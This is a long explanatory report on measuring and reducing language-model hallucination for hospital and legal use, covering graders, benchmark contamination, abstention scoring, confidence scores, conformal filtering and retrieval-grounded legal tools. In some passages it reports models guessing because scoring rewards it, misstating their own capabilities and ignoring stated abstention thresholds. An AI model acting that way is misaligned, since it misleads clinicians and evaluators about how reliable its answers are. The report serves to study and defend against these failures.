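The design of a grader can matter more than its size. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues compared two designs in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, using 100 questions people had typed into Google. For each question, they produced a faithful paraphrase of the correct answer and four versions with progressively more errors. In one example, the date the US Declaration of Independence was adopted changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and then to 1781.

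A good grader's scores should fall with each version. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, where −1 means the scores put the versions in perfect order. Graders that split an answer into claims and compared each one with the correct answer had correlations between −0.94 and −0.96. Models that judged the whole answer at once had correlations between −0.70 and −0.86. These models were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the gap may be narrower now. Putting versions in order is also easier than measuring an error rate, since a grader that always reported twice the true rate would still have a correlation of −1.

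A hospital can use the same method to test its own grader. Staff could take summaries that physicians have checked, swap left and right in some, delete a "not" or change a dose in others, and count how many of these errors the grader catches. This gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, because a model's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Adding more graders has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes, which averaging their verdicts can't remove. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one grader made on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers. Three other graders gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes one cause of shared mistakes, which is that graders that see only a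 reference answer tend to give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

Graders that agree on almost every response may still disagree too often to support a deployment decision. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Most of the disagreements involved a label for partial or unclassifiable answers. The study excluded those answers from its analysis, so these disagreements hardly affected its conclusions. But if a hospital allows at most 1% errors, a 1.8% disagreement between graders could determine whether the system passes.

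### Cases and settings unlike real use

A large, well-graded test can still give a misleading error rate if its mix of questions differs from the mix the model will face in use. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of questions about drug interactions and 1% of everything else. Its error rate is 1.7% on a public test where a tenth of the questions concern drug interactions, but 5.2% on a hospital ward where 60% do. The best check is to test the model on a random sample of the requests that staff make. If that isn't possible, the hospital can ask for separate results for each kind of question and weight them to match its own use.

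Developers may also have trained a model on the test questions, or on web pages that discuss them. A model that has memorised half the answers and gets 6% of the rest wrong will have a measured error rate of 3%. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing results on public and private questions and found almost no difference.

Another check is to test the model on material from after its training. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports such a check for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on a new version built from flaws found between June and August 2026. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, since the new version has only 20 flaws and some may be impossible to exploit under its rules. But the 100% is clearly a poor guide to how Astra would do on new flaws. A hospital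 can test on recent patient records that have never left its own systems, and replace them once a vendor has seen them.

A test result depends on the model's settings as much as on the questions. Web search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's responses that contained errors, and the software around a model can have an even larger effect. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the test-maker's standard software. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Many reports compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test factuality, but a summariser also depends on software that selects which notes the model sees.

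Reporting a model's best score across effort levels, as OpenAI did for Astra, makes the model look better than it is, even if effort makes no difference. If a model is wrong 3% of the time at each of five effort levels, and the vendor tests each level on a separate set of 500 questions, the lowest of the five measured error rates will average about 2.1%.

According to *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because these cover the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper limit. A buyer should ask which setting was used to measure a factuality score, and ask for the score at the setting that staff will use.

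### The GPT-6 Astra figure

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a post that gave its score on an "internal hallucination benchmark". *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the page to show that the score had changed twice by the following evening. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed with it.

| Time of copy (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
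|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system and then an internet outage. Later it said it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Most readers would have first seen the post when it gave the 2% figure.

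Four other metrics changed between the early copies and the 5:20 p.m. copy. On a hard mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Two Anthropic models' scores on a health test rose, which went against OpenAI's interests.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the models available to users perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, also thought it normal for scores to shift in the final hours before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that better scores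 help its marketing.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right about the hallucination rate, because the system card, which should explain the tests, gives too little detail. Reuel and Hardy noted that it "doesn't even include the number of test items". With 200 items, rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about eight errors and four, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 1,000 items, they would mean 42 errors and 20, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rates for both models fell by similar amounts, which suggests a change in the questions or the grading more than random variation, but this is a guess.

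The figure may not measure factuality in the usual sense. OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Alignment" and does not define it there. Elsewhere in the launch post, it says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, based on a "capability-hallucination evaluation". This is probably the same test, since Sol's 12.2% is about three times Astra's 4.2%. If so, the 4.2% includes cases such as a model claiming that it can open a file when it can't, and is little evidence of how often it gets a drug dose wrong.

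Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on AA-Omniscience, but these rates are not comparable with 4.2% either, because the test uses an unusual denominator. Astra did better than Sol on all the published figures, but a hospital cannot use any of them to determine whether Astra meets a 1% limit.

Chen suggested that companies state what has changed whenever they revise a published score. OpenAI did this for some of Astra's other results. The change log in Astra's system card records that OpenAI revised the model's health scores on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration, although the entry doesn't give the old values or describe the fault.

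### What a usable factuality report must state

- What counted as an error, including whether unsupported statements and omissions counted, and how the testers graded severity.
- What the percentage is a share of (claims, answers given or all questions), and how the testers counted abstentions and claims they couldn't settle.
- The number of cases and of errors, how the testers chose the cases, and how many came from the same patient, document or conversation.
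- The upper bound or interval, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and whether it allows for the grader's mistakes as well as for chance in the choice of cases.
- Who or what graded the answers, the grader's sensitivity and specificity on answers from this particular system, the number of human labels behind those estimates, and whether the published rate is raw or corrected.
- The exact model version, the test date, the instructions, the effort level, the surrounding software, and whether the model could search the web.
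- Any differences between that setup and the product that customers receive.
- Whether the model could have seen the test cases in training, and how the testers checked.
- How many times the testers ran the test, and whether the score is the average, the best or the only result.
- The pass mark and the date on which someone fixed it.
- Who ran the test and who paid for it.
- Every revision since publication, with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason.

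## Withholding uncertain answers and claims

A system that makes more errors than a hospital allows may still be usable if software withholds the answers or claims most likely to be wrong. Staff then see fewer answers, and a smaller share of them are wrong. How well this works depends on how accurately doubtful answers can be identified, which is harder because models guess instead of abstaining.

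### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (OpenAI preprint, 2025; *Nature*, 2026) trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate text but makes errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. According to the preprint, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

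The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a good estimate of how much is missing from that text. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. When a birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no basis for choosing a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

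In symbols, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

**error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%, so the round figure of 20% holds only for very large training sets.

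Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a birthday that is not in its training text, the model classifies no better than chance, so it will be wrong almost every time it states one. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which would raise the error rate.

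This bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program's δ is large. Developers could move a model toward this behavior in the second stage, post-training, which turns a model that imitates text into an assistant.

The way developers score models is an obstacle to withholding uncertain answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. The preprint examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. This analysis identifies an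 incentive to guess but doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing it explains.

### When an answer is worth giving

The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect a score of:

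**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)**

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5, three at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9. (The preprint prints two for t = 0.75, which seems to be a slip.)

The rule changes the picture given by OpenAI's SimpleQA figures. The table shows scores per 100 questions.

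| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. At both thresholds in the table, though, either model would have done better by replying "I don't know" to everything. A system scores above zero only if its accuracy among the answers it gives is higher than t, and both models got fewer than half of their answers right. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had told the models about these penalties.

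Current models do much better, but they still score below zero on hard questions if the threshold is high enough. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, which would give it a score of 43 at t = 0.75 but −29 at t = 0.9.

A hospital can choose the threshold t by comparing harms. Suppose a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. If a nurse can phone a pharmacist whenever the system abstains, with no real harm from doing so, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If there is nobody to phone, and having no answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold falls to 80%.

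This threshold applies to the least certain answer the system gives, whereas the tolerance limits the average error rate. If a well-calibrated system answers only when it is at least 90% confident, it will be more confident than that in most of its answers, and perhaps 3% of all its answers will be wrong. A hospital that tolerates 1% errors may therefore not need a threshold as high as 99%.

### Telling models the penalty

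The OpenAI preprint proposes open-rubric evaluation, which means stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions on popular tests. Without a stated penalty, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. A model given the penalty could adjust its caution to each test. The preprint also argues for changing the main tests instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests, because developers will keep optimising for the scores that people watch.

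*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a write-up of a lecture by Adam Kalai at MIT, describes an experiment with open rubrics. The researchers put each SimpleQA question to a model twice. If the two answers agreed, they kept the first, and otherwise they recorded an abstention. This lowered both the hallucination rate and the number of right answers for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the more careful versions looked worse under ordinary scoring but better under an open rubric. The lecture notes mention that one developer, Anthropic, has changed its scoring. In 2026 it used a test scored like AA-Omniscience, with one point off for each wrong answer. That fixes the confidence threshold t at 0.5, so the test still rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

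Stating a penalty helps only if it changes how models answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models and found that abstention depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the value of t. With the rule stated at t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

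The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

Larger models respond more to the confidence threshold, t. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but that at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a way to find the threshold a model actually uses, by fitting a curve of how often the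 model abstains at each level of confidence and finding the point where answering and abstaining are equally likely.

A hospital that tells a model to answer only if it is 95% sure should therefore not assume this sets a 95% threshold. One simple test is to ask the same questions with a lower and a higher threshold. A model that follows the instruction will never decline a question at the lower threshold and answer it at the higher one. Moon ran this test across five thresholds, and the worst model version failed it on 40% of questions.

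Training a model to abstain according to the stated threshold can also produce fragile results. One model that Moon trained this way answered only about 1% of questions at t = 0.75, but more than 90% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". Hospitals often add style instructions like this one, and few would think to retest the system afterwards.

### Where confidence comes from

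Keeping the threshold outside the model is usually safer. Ordinary software can collect a confidence score for each answer and show only the answers that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the number of answers shown, however the model interprets its instructions. The main difficulty is getting a reliable confidence score for each answer.

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Models tend to overstate their confidence, and those in Moon's study reported nearly full confidence almost every time, so their ratings were useless for telling good answers from bad.

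Software can get more information from the same model with a second request, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The software then reads the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 2,000 trivia questions, and averaged the results over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85.

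| Source of the score | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| The same, calibrated on 500 marked answers | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| A separately trained selector, also calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Calibration here means adjusting scores to match how often answers are right on questions with known answers. If answers scored at 90% are right only 60% of the time, the adjustment turns 90% into 60%. The cutoff then reflects the actual chance that an answer is right, but the answers stay in the same order, so calibration cannot make the score better at picking out errors. Terven and colleagues trained the selector on 8,000 candidate answers to learn which ones tend to be right, so it can improve how well errors are picked out. They also tried retraining the answering model to abstain, which gave no consistent gain.

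Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement after grouping answers by meaning, so that "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" count as the same answer. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the formula as:

**semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)**

The sum runs over the different meanings, and p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Suppose we ask a model a nurse's question about a dose ten times and estimate each probability by counting the answers. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven give one dose and three give another, it is 0.61. If all ten give different doses, it is 2.30.

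Agreement is a poor test for errors that a model makes consistently. Dong and colleagues asked a model each of their training questions six times, and their scheme has a category for questions that the model always answered wrongly with zero entropy, meaning that it repeated the same mistake. The model in Nairobi could well have misread the abbreviation "FGC" ten times out of ten. Asking repeatedly also multiplies the computation needed. To avoid this, Dong and colleagues trained another model to predict from the question alone how the repeated answers would turn out.

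A program can also learn which patterns in a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, tend to accompany errors. Ermilova and colleagues built a calibrator that works this way. The activations can contain information about errors that the model's words lack, but a hospital can read them only if it runs the model itself or the vendor gives it access.

### Reading a curve of error against coverage

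To judge how useful a confidence score is, testers sort the test answers from most to least confident. For each cutoff, they plot coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among the answers above it on the vertical axis. The right-hand end of the curve shows the error rate when the system answers everything, and raising the cutoff moves left along the curve.

A useless score produces a flat line, because withholding answers removes the same share of right and wrong answers. A perfect score removes every wrong answer first, so if a model is right on 70% of questions, its error rate reaches zero at 70% coverage.

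Real curves lie in between. Moon calibrated the 12 small models' probability of "True" and applied a threshold in software. The averages give four points on a curve.

| Threshold | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% |

A hospital would find its tolerance on the vertical axis and read off the coverage where the curve crosses it. It could use these models for about a fifth of questions if it tolerated a 20% error rate, but not at all if it tolerated only 1%. A stronger model would have a much lower error rate before withholding any answers, but its owner would still need to see the curve, because even withholding many answers may not reduce the error rate much if the model's confidence score is unreliable.

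Two systems should be compared at the same coverage, because a vendor could otherwise make a product look more accurate by having it answer fewer questions. In Terven and colleagues' study, at a threshold of 0.65, the calibrated probability of "True" and the trained selector each let through about 40% of the trivia questions. The error rate was 23.0% with the calibrated probability and 16.2% with the selector, so the selector was better at choosing which answers to show.

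The left-hand end of a curve is easy to misread because so few answers remain there. When the threshold on the calibrated probability of "True" was 0.85, only two of 2,000 answers remained. Both were right, but two answers are too few to estimate an error rate. A hospital with a 1% limit needs about 300 error-free answers to confirm that it meets the limit, so at 4% coverage it would have to ask 7,500 questions. It should also choose the cutoff on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another, because the cutoff that looks best on a given set does so partly by chance.

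Curves also change with the questions. Terven and colleagues took a selector trained and calibrated on trivia and tested it on 500 questions that people had typed into a search engine. At the 0.85 threshold, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 34% were marked wrong. Some of these were grading errors, because the software marked any answer wrong if it did not match a stored one. A reviewer checked 62 of these mismatches from both question sets and found that 40 were right. Even after these corrections, there was no clear evidence that the selector did better on the search questions than a system that always abstains.

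Moon found a similar problem when moving a threshold between two sets of trivia-style questions. A threshold calibrated on the easier set let through too many wrong answers on the harder one, and a threshold calibrated on the harder set withheld more answers than necessary on the easier one. A hospital should therefore calibrate on its own staff's questions and check which ones the system declines to answer. If these are mostly the difficult cases that staff wanted help with, high coverage on the rest may be of little use.

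### Conformal filtering

Withholding a thirty-claim summary because of one doubtful claim also discards the other 29. Conformal filtering instead removes only the doubtful claims, and sets the cutoff for removal so that a stated share of the filtered texts will contain no false claim. It adapts an older statistical method, conformal prediction, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) worked out how to apply to a model's free text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

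A hospital willing to accept errors in 10% of summaries would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 model-written summaries from the same kind of use. These are the calibration cases.
2. Split each summary into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
3. Have clinicians mark each claim as supported by the patient's record or not.
4. For each summary, write down the highest score that any unsupported claim received, or zero if it has none.
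5. Sort these 99 numbers from smallest to largest. The 90th is the cutoff.
6. In every new summary, remove each claim that scores at or below the cutoff, and join up the rest.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.82. A new summary gives the patient's diagnosis (scored 0.95), a current drug (0.91) and a reason for intubation (0.64). The software keeps the diagnosis and the drug and removes the reason.

The position of the cutoff in the sorted list comes from a short formula, in which n is the number of calibration cases and α is the share of texts that may contain an error:

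**position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up**

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90. We can see why the method works by imagining that clinicians also marked the new summary and wrote down the highest score among its unsupported claims. If the new summary is the same sort of case as the other 99, that score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list of 100. In 90 of those 100 positions, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the filter removes every unsupported claim in the summary.

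This reasoning holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but their quality determines how much text survives. If poor scores rate some false claims highly, the cutoff rises, and the filter has to remove many true claims to meet the guarantee.

A stricter limit needs more calibration cases. The hospital needs at least 99 for α = 1% and at least 249 for α = 0.4%. With exactly 99 cases at α = 1%, the cutoff is the highest number on the list, so one confidently stated falsehood among those cases could make the filter remove nearly everything.

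Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. The share of answers with no false claim rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, and the method kept most of the claims. Even at 95%, one answer in 20 contains an error, so a hospital that tolerated errors in only 1% of answers would need a far stricter cutoff.

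In the hospital's case, the guarantee covers only groundedness, because the clinicians compared the claims with the patient's record. The filter could therefore let through the false statement about psychedelic mushrooms that appears in Rebecca Green's record.

### Where the guarantee falls short

The guarantee holds on average over all cases. Suppose 90% of a hospital's questions are routine and 10% concern rare drugs. If 5% of the filtered answers to routine questions contain an error and 55% of those about rare drugs do, the overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but that figure would badly mislead a doctor asking about a rare drug.

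Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of gap in biographies. After filtering, answers were much less likely to be correct when they were about people who probably appeared rarely in the training data. No method can guarantee a given error rate for every individual case without strong assumptions, but the paper shows how to guarantee it within chosen groups, such as areas of medicine. The hospital has to choose the groups beforehand and collect enough cases in each.

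They also show how much text a strict guarantee can remove. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a four-sentence answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering it to guarantee a 90% chance that the remaining text was free of errors removed nearly all of it. Their method kept almost the whole answer, but only by lowering the guarantee to 63%. Across their medical questions, better confidence scores raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a 90% guarantee. To keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, they had to let the guarantee vary between about 50% and 85%. Guarantees in that range could help a reader decide what to check first, but a 63% chance that a text is free of errors is close to useless for an emergency doctor with no time to check anything.

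Filtering out uncertain claims can remove an entire answer. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, using models that were given reference material. When they required a high level of factuality, many answers came out empty or nearly so. The usual measure can hide this problem because it counts an empty answer as factual. Suppose a filter empties 60 answers out of 100, and 10 of the remaining 40 contain a false claim. By the usual measure, 90% of the outputs are factual, although a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the error rate among those. They also check whether the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question.

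Filtered text can also read badly or no longer follow logically. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that developers often have a language model smooth over the gaps, which can bring back invented claims. A hospital that uses such a step should measure errors in the smoothed text. The filter may also remove a reasoning step that a conclusion depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such cases.

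The guarantee also stops holding if real use differs from the calibration cases. Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the mix of questions changed or when distracting material was present. Changing the model's settings can also break it, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, or the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. Tests run only at the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the filtered output would be. A vendor might change either setting to cut costs and think it too minor to mention, so the hospital's contract should require notice, and each change should trigger a new calibration.

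For medical summaries, the most serious gap is that the promise does not cover true claims that the filter removes. If a true statement about a penicillin allergy scores 0.80 and the cutoff is 0.82, the filter removes it from the summary. This counts as a success for the filter, even though it puts the patient in more danger. A hospital should check the filtered summaries as well as the originals against its list of required contents. The software should also leave a visible note wherever it has withheld something, such as "allergy information withheld, see record", so the doctor knows to look.

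## Grounding answers in sources and checking claims automatically

A confidence score can't reveal a mistake that a model consistently makes with high confidence. To catch such a mistake, software has to compare the answer with evidence from outside the model. Most systems that do this use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Many systems also add citations, and some automatically check each claim before showing the answer.

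### One question from search to release

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) shows Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, giving the wrong test for laws that restrict abortion in the US. The tool relied on the "undue burden" test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Casey*, which the Court overruled in 2022. Judges now ask only whether the law has a rational basis. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned.

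The search can find the wrong document. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question. An embedding search turns texts into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it can find documents that use different wording. Neither method measures legal authority, so an old opinion that discusses undue burden at length may rank high. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real order by another judge. They suspect that the search matched the word "judge", which appears nine times in the order, and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

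The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. U.S.*, had counted collateral as a return of the money lent, when the Court had held the opposite. Another of its answers attributed a defendant's position to the court. This mistake is easy to make with court opinions because judges describe arguments at length before rejecting them.

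The system then attaches citations, which can be real but useless. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described citations that did not support the claim. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case, but the case "does not say what the AI assistant said it says".

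*Reynolds* exists and describes the undue burden test, so it passes on the first two questions, but it fails on the third. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should grade legal answers on this third question, whether the cited authority licenses the claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and before that court.

Next, a checker compares each claim with the passage cited for it. It would have a good chance of catching the *Robers* error, because the opinion contradicts the claim. It would probably wrongly pass a sentence about undue burden, because *Reynolds* supports it. Catching that error takes other evidence, such as a citator, a database that records which cases later courts have overruled. Even a citator check could miss the error, since Lexis's citator correctly gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol, and the software would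 have had to look up *Casey* as well.

Finally, the system releases the answer, repairs it or blocks it. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, describe a World Bank tool that answers from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports and links each claim to a page. When the library can't support an answer, the tool declines to answer, gives a reason and suggests another way to ask. Over five months, 2,259 people in 116 countries registered. Karnatak and colleagues associate sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, which measures usefulness, not accuracy.

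Software can repair a claim that fails the check by rewriting it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that traces each claim in a finished answer to its source and corrects the claim if necessary. The model that writes the correction can also misstate the source, so the software should check the new claim the same way.

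### How often grounded answers are wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools in spring 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They registered 202 questions in advance and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but this was true at most in that the links led to real documents.

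Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable when it gave a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, such as a refusal or an answer without sources, to 62% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI did so for 18%. Among the remaining answers, roughly 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

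These products have changed since, so the results are out of date. In July 2025 Vals AI collected answers to 200 legal research questions for a newer test. The three specialised legal products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the open web, scored 80%. Access to legal databases mainly improved the sources, on which the legal products scored six points higher on average. An inaccurate answer in this test may not contain a hallucination, so the error rate of about 20% can't be compared with the 17% from 2024. Buyers also can't use the test to find out whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved, because participation was voluntary and the published results include neither company's product.

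In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems of their own by combining two search methods with four models, which let them change one part at a time. They asked 149 questions about the EU's data protection law and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. They also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each law. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

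| Model and search method | Data protection, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | Data protection, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5, embedding | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4, keyword | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4, embedding | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
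| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

On the benchmark, changing only the search method raised GPT-5's rate on the civil code from 8.3% to 22.0%. The search method therefore matters about as much as the model, and a vendor who names only the model behind a product leaves it out.

The rankings were less consistent across the two sets of questions than Das and colleagues say. Llama did badly on both, but GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code benchmark and tied for second-worst on the expert's questions about the same code. A law firm that chose it based on the benchmark would have ended up with one of the worst performers on questions like the expert's.

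GPT-4 with keyword search made an average of 13.5 claims per answer on data protection. Only 2.9% of the claims were unsupported, but 31% of the answers contained at least one. That is close to the 33% expected if errors were independent, so these errors were spread across many answers rather than concentrated in a few.

A stricter measure in the paper is harder to interpret. It is supposed to count only claims that the evidence contradicts. These are a subset of the unsupported claims, so the strict rate should not be higher than the ordinary rate, but for several systems it is. Until someone explains this, it is safer to use the ordinary rates.

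### HalluHard

A model can cite a suitable paper and still invent what the paper found. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to catch this. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions for each three-turn conversation, and the instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

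In the first three subjects, the grader takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. Many earlier automatic graders read only search-engine snippets, which can easily leave out the passage needed to check a claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the grader marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, function or argument.

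| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
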